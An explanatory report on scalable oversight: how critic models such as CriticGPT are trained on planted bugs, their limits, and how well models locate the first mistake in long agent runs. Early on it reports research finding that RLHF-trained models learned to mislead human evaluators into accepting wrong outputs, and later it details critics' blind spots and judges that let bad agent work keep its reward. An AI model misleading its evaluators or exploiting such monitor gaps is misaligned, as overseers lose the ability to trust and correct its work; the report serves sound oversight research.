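# Limits of critique training on long, multi-part and execution-dependent tasks

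## How critics are trained on planted errors

A critic is a language model that writes down the flaws in a piece of work, usually the output of another language model. Developers want critics because the standard way of training an assistant depends on people judging its answers, and people often judge long or technical answers badly. The best-known method for training a critic is CriticGPT, which OpenAI published in June 2024. Paid programmers plant a bug in a short piece of model-written code and then rate critiques of the altered code, and the critic learns from the ratings. It is unclear whether skill learned this way carries over to long agent runs, errors spread across files, or bugs that appear only when code runs. The CriticGPT paper raises some of these doubts.

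### Why raters need help

The standard way to train an assistant is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or score a model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those scores, because having people rate every sample during training would cost far too much. The developer then trains the first model to produce outputs with high predicted scores. The reward model learns to reproduce the raters' mistakes, so if a wrong answer looks right to them, training pushes the assistant towards more answers like it.

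Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) provide direct evidence of this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two small models with RLHF, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs, and showed people outputs from before and after the training. Evaluators had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program, and they could run the programs on their own test cases. RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on the code. The exact numbers depend on the time limits and, for code, on a reward that the researchers designed to imitate a habit they had seen in raters, who checked programs with a couple of easy tests. The direction of the change, however, matches what the theory predicts.

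Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system whose work the supervisor cannot reliably check. *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (OpenAI, 2022) gives two everyday examples: finding every bug in a codebase and finding every factual error in a long essay. A critic helps because confirming a bug that somebody has already pointed out takes much less work than finding it. The critic searches for errors, and a person judges what it finds.

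### The predecessor: critiques of summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, built the closest predecessor of CriticGPT, also at OpenAI. Their models summarised one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a short story, and then criticised the summary. In one example, the summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the kingdom is inside a video game. The team collected over 6,000 of these summarisation questions with summaries, had labellers write critiques, and fine-tuned models to reproduce them. This is supervised learning, in which the model imitates human examples and is not trained with a reward.

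To test the result, the researchers asked labellers to list as many flaws in a summary as they could, either alone or with eight model-written critiques on the screen. Labellers with critiques found about 50% more flaws. They might simply have accepted whatever the model suggested, so the researchers also tested whether the critiques helped people find known flaws. Some labellers wrote summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and recorded it. Other labellers found that flaw 27% of the time unaided and 45% of the time with the model's critiques. The writers of the misleading summaries judged about the same share of these labellers' critiques valid in both conditions (71% with help, 73% without).

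Two weaknesses of this work shaped later research. First, Saunders and colleagues noted that a model that imitates labellers is unlikely to write a critique that no labeller would have written. Second, a person can check a summary in about ten minutes, which leaves little room for a model's critiques to help. Saunders and colleagues also found that, on summaries, their models were better at recognising that an answer was flawed than at naming the flaw, and larger models did not close the gap.

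### Planting the bug

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used RLHF instead of imitation and worked with code instead of summaries. They also built the training data around flaws known in advance, which Saunders and colleagues had used to check their experiment.

CriticGPT, a model of the GPT-4 family, takes a question and an answer as input. Almost all the pairs came from the data OpenAI was using to train ChatGPT, and the team kept responses that were at least half Python by line count. The model writes critiques in a fixed format, quoting passages from the answer and commenting on each. In the paper's running example, a user asks for a function that opens files only inside a directory named "/safedir", and ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's path starts with that string. CriticGPT quotes the line and correctly objects that a similarly named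 directory would pass the check. For example, a path in "/safedir_old" starts with the same characters.

To make a training example, a contractor takes an answer of this sort and inserts a bug, a step called tampering. In one illustration, a function should return a list of n separate empty lists, and the contractor changes it to repeat a single empty list n times. The two results look identical when printed, but in the altered version all n entries are the same object, so changing one changes them all. The contractor then describes the bug in writing, as if they had caught it in code review.

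The contractor then checked that the bug was hard enough by running an existing critic on the altered code three times. The three critiques differed because a language model samples its output partly at random. Contractors were told to submit the bug only if at least one critique missed it, and otherwise to invent a trickier one. A bug that the critic found twice in three tries could therefore still pass, and OpenAI did not strictly enforce the rule. Even so, the bugs became noticeably harder for both the researchers and the critics to spot. The team replaced the contractors' critic with a newer one twice during the project, so some bugs were aimed at ChatGPT and others at an early CriticGPT.

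Planting bugs by hand is expensive, but McAleese and colleagues gave several reasons for doing it rather than simply collecting critiques of ordinary answers. Style sways raters, so their preference for one critique over another may be weak evidence of which one found the bug. Raters may be unable to verify an obscure claim, and they may never notice a serious problem that every critique they see has missed. Many ordinary answers also contain no severe flaw, so a critic learns little from them. A planted bug gives the rater something like an answer key. An existing collection of bugs would too, but its code would not resemble what a language model writes. They also wanted a method that would eventually work on long, open-ended tasks with no ground-truth reward, so they could not rely on a test suite for the answer key.

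They also trained critics without any tampered code, and these did far worse on both planted and natural bugs. GPT-4 replaced the human raters in that comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the main results. The researchers suspect that raters agree with one another less when they have no reference bug, and that this makes the reward model worse.

### From ratings to a trained critic

The contractor who planted the bug next sees four critiques of the altered code. Models wrote three of them, and the last is the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor scores each from 1 to 7 on a set of questions:

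- Did it mention the planted bug? (The authors call this critique-bug inclusion.)
- Did it leave out any clear and severe problem?
- Does it contain a nitpick, or a problem that does not exist?
- How good is it overall, compared with the others?

The team asks about these qualities separately because a single score would hide what the rater thought of each. For example, one critique may correctly describe a serious bug but also make a false claim, while another makes two true but trivial complaints. Contractors tended to score their own critiques higher than independent raters did, though they occasionally admitted that a model had done better.

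A reward model then learns to predict the overall rankings. Given a question, an answer and a critique, it outputs a number that estimates how highly a contractor would rank the critique. In the last stage of training, the critic writes critiques, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the critic to make high-scoring critiques more likely. The "policy" is the model being trained, viewed as a rule for choosing what to write next. "Proximal" means that the algorithm keeps each update small, so that the critic doesn't change too much in response to the scores from one batch.

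The reward model in this pipeline predicts the contractors' overall ranking of critiques, so the critic gets no separate reward for catching a planted bug. The bug affects the ranking only because the contractors know where it is and are instructed to favour critiques that are accurate, comprehensive and concise. The critic therefore learns to write critiques that an informed contractor would prefer. On code with a planted bug, this should be close to learning to catch the bug, since contractors can easily see which critiques mention it. If contractors don't know where the bugs are, the critiques they prefer may not be the ones that catch them.

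### Force Sampling Beam Search

A longer critique is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. The standard measures of this trade-off are recall, the share of real flaws that the critic catches, and precision, the share of reported flaws that are real. A critic that flags every line has perfect recall but very low precision.

With reinforcement learning alone, CriticGPT produced more precise critiques than ChatGPT prompted to do the same job, but they could be less comprehensive on naturally occurring bugs. To correct for this, McAleese and colleagues applied a search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search after training.

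1. Append to the critique the characters that open a quoted block, which forces the critic to pick out a passage and comment on it. Sample four continuations.
2. Score the four with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Remove the end marker from each of the two, along with any closing paragraph that quotes nothing, force another quotation, and sample four continuations of each.
4. Go on in this way until there have been four rounds in all.

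The opening round yields 4 critiques. Each of the three later rounds yields 2 × 4 = 8. The total is 4 × (2 × 3 + 1) = 28, and from these 28 the procedure selects the critique with the highest value of

rm_score + LENGTH_MODIFIER × num_highlights

Here rm_score is the reward model's score, num_highlights is the number of quoted passages with comments, and LENGTH_MODIFIER is a number that the user sets. In a made-up example, if a critique with two highlights scores 1.0 and one with five scores 0.4, the shorter critique ranks higher when the modifier is zero. Raising the modifier to 0.3 brings the totals to 1.6 and 1.9, so the longer one ranks higher. The bonus is the same for true and false comments, so only the reward model's score can penalize the false ones.

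The researchers tried four settings, at which CriticGPT averaged two, three, four and five highlights, and used the four-highlight version for most of their reported results. They did not know which setting is best for training an assistant, because finding out would require a separate round of RLHF data collection at each setting, which they judged too expensive.

### What CriticGPT achieved in 2024

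The team tested the critic on code with planted bugs that had been kept out of training, and on code with natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made unprompted and an earlier rater had caught and described. Contractors compared critiques of the same code without knowing who or what had written them.

Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques of planted bugs to human ones more than 80% of the time. The paper summarises such comparisons with Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. If critics A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the chance that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)). A 100-point lead therefore corresponds to a 64% chance of being preferred, and a lead of about 240 points corresponds to 80%.

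On natural bugs, the paper reports that CriticGPT's critiques were preferred over human critiques 62.8% of the time and over ChatGPT's 62.7% of the time. Both figures round to 63%, so they are easy to confuse. *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, gives 63% for the comparison with ChatGPT.

How impressive the critic's lead is depends on the human reviewers. They were contractors from the pool OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, and they reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each example, compared with the ten minutes that Wen and colleagues allowed. The largest factor that McAleese and colleagues named for the contractors' worse performance was that they wrote shorter reviews, ahead of unfamiliarity with particular libraries and the difficulty of some bugs. So part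 of the critic's lead comes from writing more, which is useful in a reviewer but different from finding bugs that an experienced programmer cannot. McAleese and colleagues thought it was surely possible to find people who would beat the models.

Critics also made more false claims than people did. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques, mostly by deleting comments, produced fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone. Raters preferred these edited critiques to those of unassisted contractors 60% of the time. CriticGPT did at least as well without editing, so the contractors helped mainly by removing false claims.

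A further experiment ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had marked "flawless", most of them for non-programming tasks. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of those cases judged that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second rater reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, the rate was 6%. The comparison somewhat favors the critic because the 24% covers only answers it had already flagged, though flagging answers is part of a critic's job. On hard competition programming problems, however, critiques did not significantly help raters choose the correct solution.

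All of this describes models of the GPT-4 generation. OpenAI later trained a code reviewer for practical use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that CriticGPT had shaped their methods but "was designed for simpler tasks" and did not suit deployment. Other researchers have changed the source of supervision. *Critique-RL* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train critics without labels from a stronger supervisor, and found that a critic's feedback can become more helpful while its ability to tell good answers from bad ones stops improving. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports experiments in which critiques from a weaker model improved a stronger one, provided the critiques were good enough.

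### The limits the authors named

McAleese and colleagues list four limitations at the end of their paper, including that the code snippets in their evaluation were typically quite short. The critic saw no other files and could not navigate a repository, so the setting resembled the ChatGPT of 2024 and, in their words, "does not represent the agents we should expect in the future".

Nitpicks and invented bugs were rarer than with ChatGPT, but their absolute rate remained "quite high". The paper's appendix includes a critique of a short encryption program, with a note that at least one of the comments is a hallucination. Such comments do damage because the people reading them produce training labels, and OpenAI reported that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing them.

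OpenAI's research on CriticGPT did not cover bugs spread across many lines of a program, which can be hard to locate or even explain. CriticGPT writes each comment beneath a quoted passage, a format that suits errors a reviewer can point to in one place. OpenAI's announcement listed dispersed errors as future work.

Lastly, the critic gives only one critique, which may be much weaker than a procedure with several turns, such as debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a human judge, or consultancy, in which one model explains and defends an answer while a person asks it questions. OpenAI also warned that if a task is complex enough, even an expert with a model's help may be unable to evaluate the result.

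## What short inputs with one planted error teach

The limitations that McAleese and colleagues listed mostly concern their tests, but the critic's training data had the same limits. It consisted of short blocks of code, many with a known bug. A critic trained only on such code may learn habits that fail elsewhere, and the CriticGPT paper contains direct evidence of one such habit.

### What the training examples contained

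McAleese and colleagues took the largest block of code from each ChatGPT response that passed the half-Python filter and treated it as the answer. They discarded everything else, including any explanation and any smaller block meant to go with that code. The critic therefore received a user's question and a single piece of code.

The lengths below are in tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. Ninety-five per cent of answers are no longer than the 95th-percentile figure.

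| Training answers | Mean question | Mean answer | 95th-percentile answer | Mean model-written critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 92 | 313 | 547 | 226 |
| Tampered | 110 | 396 | 660 | 310 |

Assuming about ten tokens per line, the average tampered answer is about forty lines of Python, and only one in twenty is longer than 66 lines. Critiques of these answers are on average nearly four fifths as long as the code. At that length, a critic can comment on almost everything, which would be unworkable for a whole repository.

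The paper describes tampered answers as the large majority of the training data, but dividing its token totals by its averages suggests a smaller majority, about 7,300 tampered answers to 5,700 unmodified ones. Contractors could also plant more than one bug in an answer, and they scored each bug separately.

### Three assumptions in the data

Training a critic on short inputs with one planted error assumes that the critic can see all of the work at once, that each flaw can be quoted from one place, and that reading the text is enough to find it. Rewarding the critic for catching a known bug reinforces these assumptions.

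A critic reviewing forty lines of code never has to decide what to read. The contractor and the reward model see the same short text, so they can judge a critique from that text alone. A critic reviewing a repository has to choose which files to open, remember what an earlier function is supposed to do, and decide when it has read enough. The CriticGPT reward cannot favour a critic that does these things well, because the training examples never require them.

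The assumption about quoting comes partly from how contractors score critiques. To get credit for the planted bug, a critique only needs to quote the altered line and explain the problem. But if one function returns a distance in metres and another expects feet, each function is reasonable alone, and the critic has to attach its complaint to one of them or quote both. Force Sampling Beam Search further encourages quoting by rewarding extra quotations and deleting any closing paragraph that quotes nothing, which is where a critic might naturally discuss how the parts fit together.

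Contractors know about a planted bug because they wrote it, so they can recognise a correct critique without running anything. The critic they use to check a bug's difficulty also reads the code without running it. A failure that depends on a library version or on the timing of two processes is hard to plant in a single block of code. If a critic warned that nobody could judge the code without running it, the warning would match no planted bug, even if it was sensible.

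The critic may still work well on longer tasks. A model of the GPT-4 family has a great deal of knowledge from its earlier training, and practice on short code doesn't necessarily erase it. But the reward can also teach a critic to leave out errors it might otherwise have reported.

### What the critic learned to leave out

For most of their project, McAleese and colleagues mainly measured how often a critique included the planted bug. In an appendix, they compare this with how often critiques of natural bugs were comprehensive, meaning that they left out no clear and severe problem. Relative to ChatGPT, the critic trained with reinforcement learning alone did better on planted bugs than on natural ones. The appendix adds that "it learns to omit many types of error that were rarer" among planted bugs.

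Suppose, for example, that a correct comment raises a critique's score by 3 points and a false alarm lowers it by 1. A comment that is right with probability p raises the score on average when 3p is greater than 1 − p, so when p is above one quarter. Now take an error that is common in ordinary code but rare among planted bugs. In training, signs of this error will usually be false alarms, so the critic scores best by ignoring them. It may then also ignore them in ordinary code, where they would often be worth reporting.

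McAleese and colleagues don't test this explanation or name any of the omitted error types. They give two reasons why the critic trained with reinforcement learning alone could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT on natural bugs. The critic gave up some recall for precision, and it had received less training compute than the production version of ChatGPT.

To separate these effects, OpenAI trained a version of ChatGPT with less data and a setup closer to the critic's. CriticGPT beat this version on both precision and recall, even on natural bugs. So training on planted bugs produced a better critic than a comparable amount of ordinary ChatGPT training. The evidence of bias is narrower, in that the gains were larger for the kinds of error that contractors liked to plant.

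Force Sampling Beam Search improved results on both sets of bugs, so longer critiques recovered some of what the critic had left out. But the search can only select from comments the critic writes, and it ranks them with a reward model trained on the same ratings. An error the critic almost never mentions will rarely appear in any of the 28 candidates.

### Planted bugs and natural bugs

Planted bugs were more severe than natural ones on average, and people found them harder to catch. McAleese and colleagues measured severity by raters' scores and difficulty by how often human-written critiques were comprehensive. A critic trained on the harder bugs may still have trouble with the easier ones, because the two sets can differ in ways other than difficulty. The paper calls the two distributions "quite different" and lists this among its limitations.

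The natural bugs in this comparison are also an unusual sample, because an earlier rater had caught every one of them. The sample therefore excludes the errors that raters miss, which are the ones people most need a critic to find.

The experiment on competition programming, in which critiques gave no significant help, came closer to such errors. The researchers sampled many ChatGPT solutions to hard problems and used a test suite to pair solutions that passed with solutions that failed. Contractors then had twenty minutes to pick the correct solution in each pair, without running any code. The test suite had exposed the bugs, so nobody had to notice them by reading. Each bug was in a self-contained solution to one problem, so critiques can fail to help even when the input isn't long. The researchers suspected that they had used much more compute to find convincing wrong solutions than to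 write each critique. They also used an early critic without the search procedure, so the result may understate what their method could do.

Another worry about planted bugs is that the critic might learn to recognise signs of editing, such as a line in a slightly different style. To check, the team trained classifiers to detect tampered code. Small models struggled, so there was no obvious sign of tampering. Larger models did better, but it is hard to tell whether they were detecting the bugs or traces of the edit.

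Earlier research on bug detection measures more cleanly what happens when artificial bugs replace real ones. He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, studied small errors such as using the wrong variable. They trained a classifier on equal numbers of correct programs and programs with a randomly injected error, and it was nearly perfect on a test set built the same way. When they replaced the injected errors with real ones from GitHub, precision fell by 7% and recall by 56%. When they then added a large amount of correct code, to reflect how rare such bugs are in practice, precision fell to 3%.

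The classifier was much weaker than GPT-4, and the random errors it was trained on were cruder than those a contractor would insert, so we can't use these numbers to predict how CriticGPT would do. The results do show two separate problems. Real bugs looked different from the injected ones, so the classifier missed them. Correct code was also much more common than in training, so false alarms far outnumbered the real bugs it found. Planting more realistic bugs would help with the first problem but not the second.

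He et al. dealt with both problems by training in two phases. For wrong-variable bugs, the first phase used about 147,000 programs with injected errors and as many correct ones, and the second used 626 real bugs among roughly 119,000 correct functions. Dropping either phase made the detector worse. Planted bugs may therefore be useful for starting a critic's training, even if it should finish on real ones.

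### Bugs planted by models

McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to insert the bugs, which might produce errors more like those an assistant makes by itself. Several groups have since used models to insert bugs, mainly to create tasks or benchmarks for coding agents. Their results suggest that having a model insert the bugs is not enough to make them resemble an assistant's own errors.

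*BugPilot* (2025) compares two ways of getting bugs from a coding agent built on Claude Sonnet 4. When the agent was told to insert a bug, its bugs lacked variety and were typically far simpler than real ones. When it was asked to add a feature, it sometimes broke the existing code by accident. For the three models tested, the accidental bugs were harder than the deliberate ones and harder than bugs from two earlier collections. The accidental bugs are probably also closer to natural errors, because the agent didn't make them on purpose, though their difficulty alone doesn't establish that.

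In *Tricky²*, Granger, Khati and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 and a smaller OpenAI model to add exactly one bug to competition programs, choosing from a fixed list of error types such as faulty loops and conditions. The collection has 11,851 programs in C++, Python and Java, including 3,043 that contain only the original human bugs. Granger and colleagues write that natural model errors would be more realistic but are infeasible to collect at scale, because there is too little information about which code a model wrote. Their automatic check covers only syntax and compilation, so some of the inserted bugs may be implausible.

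In a small test on 135 difficult programs, a model repaired programs with both a human bug and a model-inserted bug less often than programs with bugs from either source alone, and it repaired none of the mixed C++ programs. The sample is too small to estimate the size of the effect, but the result gives some reason to doubt that skill on one bug at a time carries over to several.

Other projects relax one of the three assumptions and keep another. *SWE-Hub* (2026) describes an agent that breaks an unstated agreement between parts of a program, for example by changing a default value, so that tests fail in a component far from the edit. The reviewer has to connect distant parts of the code to find the bug, but can still quote it, because the agent favours edits that look like one coherent change. The instructions in *WitnessGym* (2026) require the inserted bug to make a specified command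 fail, so execution confirms that the bug is real, but they also ask for a "localized" bug.

Matching the mix of real errors is difficult even in a small domain. *What Bugs Do Prolog Students Write?* (2026) presents a tool that generates bugs in proportion to the errors that students make in Prolog, a logic programming language. Across 16,000 generated programs, most categories came within two percentage points of the student data. But errors involving the cut, an operator that stops Prolog from looking for further solutions, made up 6.93% of student bugs and only 1.30% of generated ones. If a critic were trained on the generated programs, these errors would be about a fifth as common in its training data as among student bugs. This matters because CriticGPT learned to omit errors that were rare in its training.

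Adding more artificial bugs to the training data doesn't necessarily help, since an inserted bug can be genuine and still be a bad training example. *RXSynth* (2026), which concerns Java programs that crash with an exception, cites experiments by Alrashedy and colleagues in which a smaller set of artificial bugs, chosen for their similarity to real ones, could work better than a larger unfiltered set. In another of their settings, training first on the full artificial set made the final detector worse.

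Training critics on accidental bugs seems the most promising of these approaches, because these bugs arise the same way natural errors do. It is still unknown whether a critic trained this way would miss fewer errors in ordinary code.

### Natural errors that experts explained

Another option is to collect errors that models made without being asked to and pay experts to explain them. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) did this for two of its five datasets. In Adversarial MedQA, clinicians reviewed a GPT-4 model's answers to difficult medical exam questions. In CELS, at least two specialists checked every sentence of 452 model-written arguments about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban.

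A model inserted the flaws in the other three datasets. Experts revised most of the flaws in GPQA Diamond Plus, a set of advanced science questions, to make them more convincing. The researchers reviewed the flaws in Modified TheoremQA, which covers mathematics and other technical subjects. They used test cases to confirm each bug in Python650, the programming dataset.

Recchia and colleagues asked models to judge whether a solution was correct and, if not, to explain the error. Another model then compared each explanation with the experts'. The table gives results for the two strongest models on three of the datasets. Its last column covers all flawed solutions, including those the model didn't flag.

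| Dataset and source of flaws | Model | Flawed solutions flagged | Correct solutions wrongly flagged | Flaw correctly explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA (natural) | o3-mini | 78% | 0% | 66% |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79% | 5% | 54% |
| GPQA Diamond Plus (inserted) | o3-mini | 96% | 45% | 62% |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92% | 42% | 65% |
| Modified TheoremQA (inserted) | o3-mini | 99% | 23% | 75% |
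| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95% | 32% | 64% |

The table can't show whether natural flaws are harder to detect than inserted ones. The models flagged more of the inserted flaws, but they also rejected many correct solutions in the two datasets with inserted flaws, so part of the difference comes from a greater readiness to object. The datasets also differ in subject, and the researchers selected the medical questions so that the GPT-4 model would get most of them wrong. The table does show that a model often rejects a flawed solution without finding the flaw that the experts had in mind.

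Planted bugs usually make an answer wrong, so a critic can work back from the wrong answer to the bug. In natural work, bad reasoning sometimes leads to a correct result, a case that planting tends to leave out. A variation on Python650 tested this case by having models find the mistakes in explanations that reached the right verdict about a program for the wrong reasons. The best model matched the experts' criticism only 24% of the time, and a human baseline reached 26%, so the experts themselves often disagreed about what was wrong.

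FindTheFlaws improves on ordinary ratings because specialists looked for errors that a general rater might miss. It doesn't solve the problem for long work, though, because the arguments in CELS average about eleven sentences and a reader can keep the whole argument in view. Expert labels are also slow to produce and imperfect, even for inputs this short. Clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each medical question, and for 97 of the 319 questions neither clinician chose the official answer. Recchia and colleagues built the collection mainly to test methods of oversight, and it is small for training a critic.

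### Transfer beyond code

The best evidence that training on planted bugs generalises comes from the "flawless" ChatGPT answers, most of which were not code. Reviewers found a serious problem 24% of the time with the critic's critiques and 6% of the time without them. In this test, McAleese and colleagues used the critic trained with reinforcement learning alone. It could still find hundreds of errors in other kinds of work, whatever it had learned to omit in code.

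Here too, when the researchers prioritised answers whose critiques the reward model scored highly, they found problems more often and saw fewer invented ones. The critic is therefore unlikely to have merely memorised a list of Python bugs.

The result is better evidence of the critic's precision than of its recall. About three quarters of the critic's reports did not lead to a substantially lower rating, and the paper doesn't report what share of answers the critic flagged. If it flagged one in four, reviewing only those answers would find as many serious problems as an unaided review of every answer (24% of a quarter is 6% of the whole), with a quarter of the work. If it flagged one in twenty, reviewing only those would save more work but miss most of the problems. The reviewers also saw the critique before they judged the answer, so some may have accepted a weak objection.

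The experiment varied the subject of the work but kept the ChatGPT setting, in which a user asks something and the assistant replies. An essay or a piece of advice can still be short enough to see all at once, and a critic can often quote its mistake from one sentence. McAleese and colleagues don't report how long these answers were or how the 24% varied with length, so the result isn't evidence for or against transfer to long work. They also don't report a direct test, which would put the same bug in forty lines of code and in four thousand, then compare how often the critic caught it.

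## Finding the first mistake in a long agent run

An agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as running a command or editing a file, and reading the results. The full record of its run is called a trajectory. Each step in it contains a thought (what the model wrote before acting), an action and the environment's response. CriticGPT typically read about forty lines of code, but a critic for agents may have to read thirty or even two hundred steps.

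A critic of a long agent run has to decide whether the run contains an error (detection) and name the step where the error lies (localisation). The most useful step to name is usually the first mistake, the earliest step that was wrong given the evidence the agent had at that point. Later steps often go wrong only because they build on it.

### Why length should make the task harder

If a critic judges each step in turn and wrongly objects to 3% of correct steps, its chance of passing a flawless n-step run is 0.97^n. It therefore flags 14% of flawless five-step answers and 95% of flawless 100-step runs. To flag only 14% of the flawless 100-step runs, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.15% per step, twenty times lower.

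False alarms also spoil localisation. Suppose the critic catches 80% of wrong steps. To name a first mistake at step m, it has to pass all m − 1 correct steps before it and then catch the mistake, which happens with probability

0.97^(m−1) × 0.8

The critic's chance of correctly identifying the first mistake is 75% if the mistake is at step 3 and 33% if it is at step 30. The critic judges both steps equally well, but before it reaches step 30 there are 29 correct steps it could wrongly flag.

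The same arithmetic suggests that training with a reward computed on short answers could favour a critic that does worse on long runs. Suppose a more cautious critic objects to only 0.5% of correct steps but catches only half of the wrong ones. If the mistake is at step 3, the cautious critic finds it in about 50% of runs, which is clearly worse than the first critic. If the mistake is at step 30, the cautious critic finds it in 43% of runs and the first critic in 33%.

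These numbers hold only if the critic's judgements of different steps are independent, which is unlikely. A critic that tends to mark down one agent's habits may object to many steps of one run and none of the next, so fewer flawless runs get a false alarm than the formula predicts. A critic that has read the whole run can also use a failing test at step 40 to reconsider step 30. But the formula is too optimistic in treating every step as equally easy to judge, because a late step may depend on a file that the agent opened long before.

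### How TRAVERSE marks the first mistake

In a September 2026 preprint, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues tested how well current models find the first mistake in real runs. They introduced a benchmark called TRAVERSE, which has 1,423 runs and 44,341 steps. In 600 of the runs, an agent tries to fix an issue in a real software repository. Another 721 are tasks in a Linux terminal, and 102 are analyses of biological data. The agents used models such as Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and none of their errors were planted.

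Annotators counted a step as a mistake only if it met three conditions:

- The agent committed to a decision that changes something, and did not merely read a file.
- The decision was wrong on the evidence available at that point, without the benefit of hindsight.
- It led the task away from any path that could still solve it.

They judged only the agent's thought and action, not the environment's response, so a reasonable guess that turned out badly does not count as a mistake. A run can also contain a mistake and still succeed if a later step makes up for it.

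Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each trajectory. A third settled disagreements, and the team discarded the few runs that remained unresolved. Rahman and colleagues report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Kappa is (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the share of cases in which annotators agree and c is the share expected by chance, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The annotators reached 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step contained the first one. This is good agreement for such long material, but the figures may slightly overstate it because the annotation tool displayed suggestions from language models for at least some runs, though annotators had instructions to check every step themselves.

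The preprint is visibly a draft. For example, it describes the benchmark as a selection from a corpus of 2,518 runs, but the benchmark has 600 software runs and the corpus has only 565. Some of the exact figures below may change in a later version.

### Exact localisation and near misses

Each of six models received a whole trajectory with numbered steps and the definition of a mistake. The model had to return the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if it found none. The table covers only runs in which annotators marked a mistake.

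| Judge | Software, exact step | Software, within 3 steps | Terminal, exact step | Terminal, within 3 steps | Science, exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 29.9% | 53.2% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 12.1% | 30.7% | 32.2% | 54.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 24.6% | 41.9% | 39.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 32.3% | 53.5% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 31.5% | 27.7% | 46.8% | 36.8% |
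| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 32.4% | 22.7% | 39.9% | 52.6% |

No judge found the exact step in more than 26.8% of the software runs or 32.3% of the terminal runs. Many answers were close, however, and GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the mistake in nearly half of the software runs. A near miss may be good enough for a person who will read that part of the run anyway, but it is worse as a training signal because the blame would fall on a step that was fine.

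These scores come from prompted general-purpose models, so they don't show that localisation is impossible. Rahman and colleagues report that Scout, a much smaller model they trained on their own annotations, did better than the large models.

### Detection and the opposite biases of two judges

Scores for detecting failure look much better. The preprint reports them as F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). The best judges reached 69.9% on software, 88.2% on terminal tasks and 80.0% on science. Rahman and colleagues conclude that detecting failure is far easier than locating it.

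The first two scores are weak evidence of skill, because the best judges score only two or three points higher than a program that flags every run without reading it. Such a program would have perfect recall, and its precision would equal the share of flawed runs, so it would score 67.5% on software and 85.7% on terminal tasks. On science it would score 54.3%, so the judges' 80.0% reflects skill. The science runs are also the shortest, at about nine steps on average.

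GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached their scores in very different ways. In the table below, the figures for correct runs are false alarms, calculated from the published precision and recall and the numbers of correct and incorrect runs.

| Runs | Flagged by GPT-5.5 | Flagged by Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Software, with a mistake | 82% | 32% |
| Software, correct | 55% | 17% |
| Terminal, with a mistake | 98% | 92% |
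| Terminal, correct | 80% | 51% |
| Science, with a mistake | 79% | 58% |
| Science, correct | 11% | 0% |

On software tasks, GPT-5.5 caught most of the flawed runs but also flagged more than half of the correct ones. Opus 4.6 rarely flagged a run and missed about two thirds of the flawed ones. The preprint treats these as systematic biases of the two models, but Opus 4.6 flagged half of the correct runs on terminal tasks, so its reluctance to flag runs depends on the kind of task.

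The biases also affect how often a judge finds the first mistake, because a judge that answers −1 cannot name the right step. Opus 4.6 named the right step in only 7.2% of flawed software runs, largely because it flagged so few of them. When it flagged a flawed run, it named the right step about 23% of the time, compared with 27% for GPT-5.5 and 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Because of these biases, an agent trained with GPT-5.5 as the judge would often lose reward for good software work, while an agent trained with Opus 4.6 as the judge would often keep its reward for bad work.

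The false alarms also give a rough check on the 3% rate assumed earlier. Correct software runs average 36 steps. If every run had that length and GPT-5.5's false alarms were independent, its 55% would correspond to about 2% per step. The same calculation for terminal runs, which average 31 steps, gives about 5%.

### How one error leads to others

Rahman and colleagues also used the step labels to study how mistakes spread through a run. In software engineering tasks, 3.0% of steps that follow a correct step are wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps that follow a wrong one. In terminal tasks, the figures are 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of this difference may come from agents making more mistakes on hard tasks. But earlier mistakes also cause later ones. If an agent misdiagnoses a bug at step 10, it may spend the next five steps editing the wrong file.

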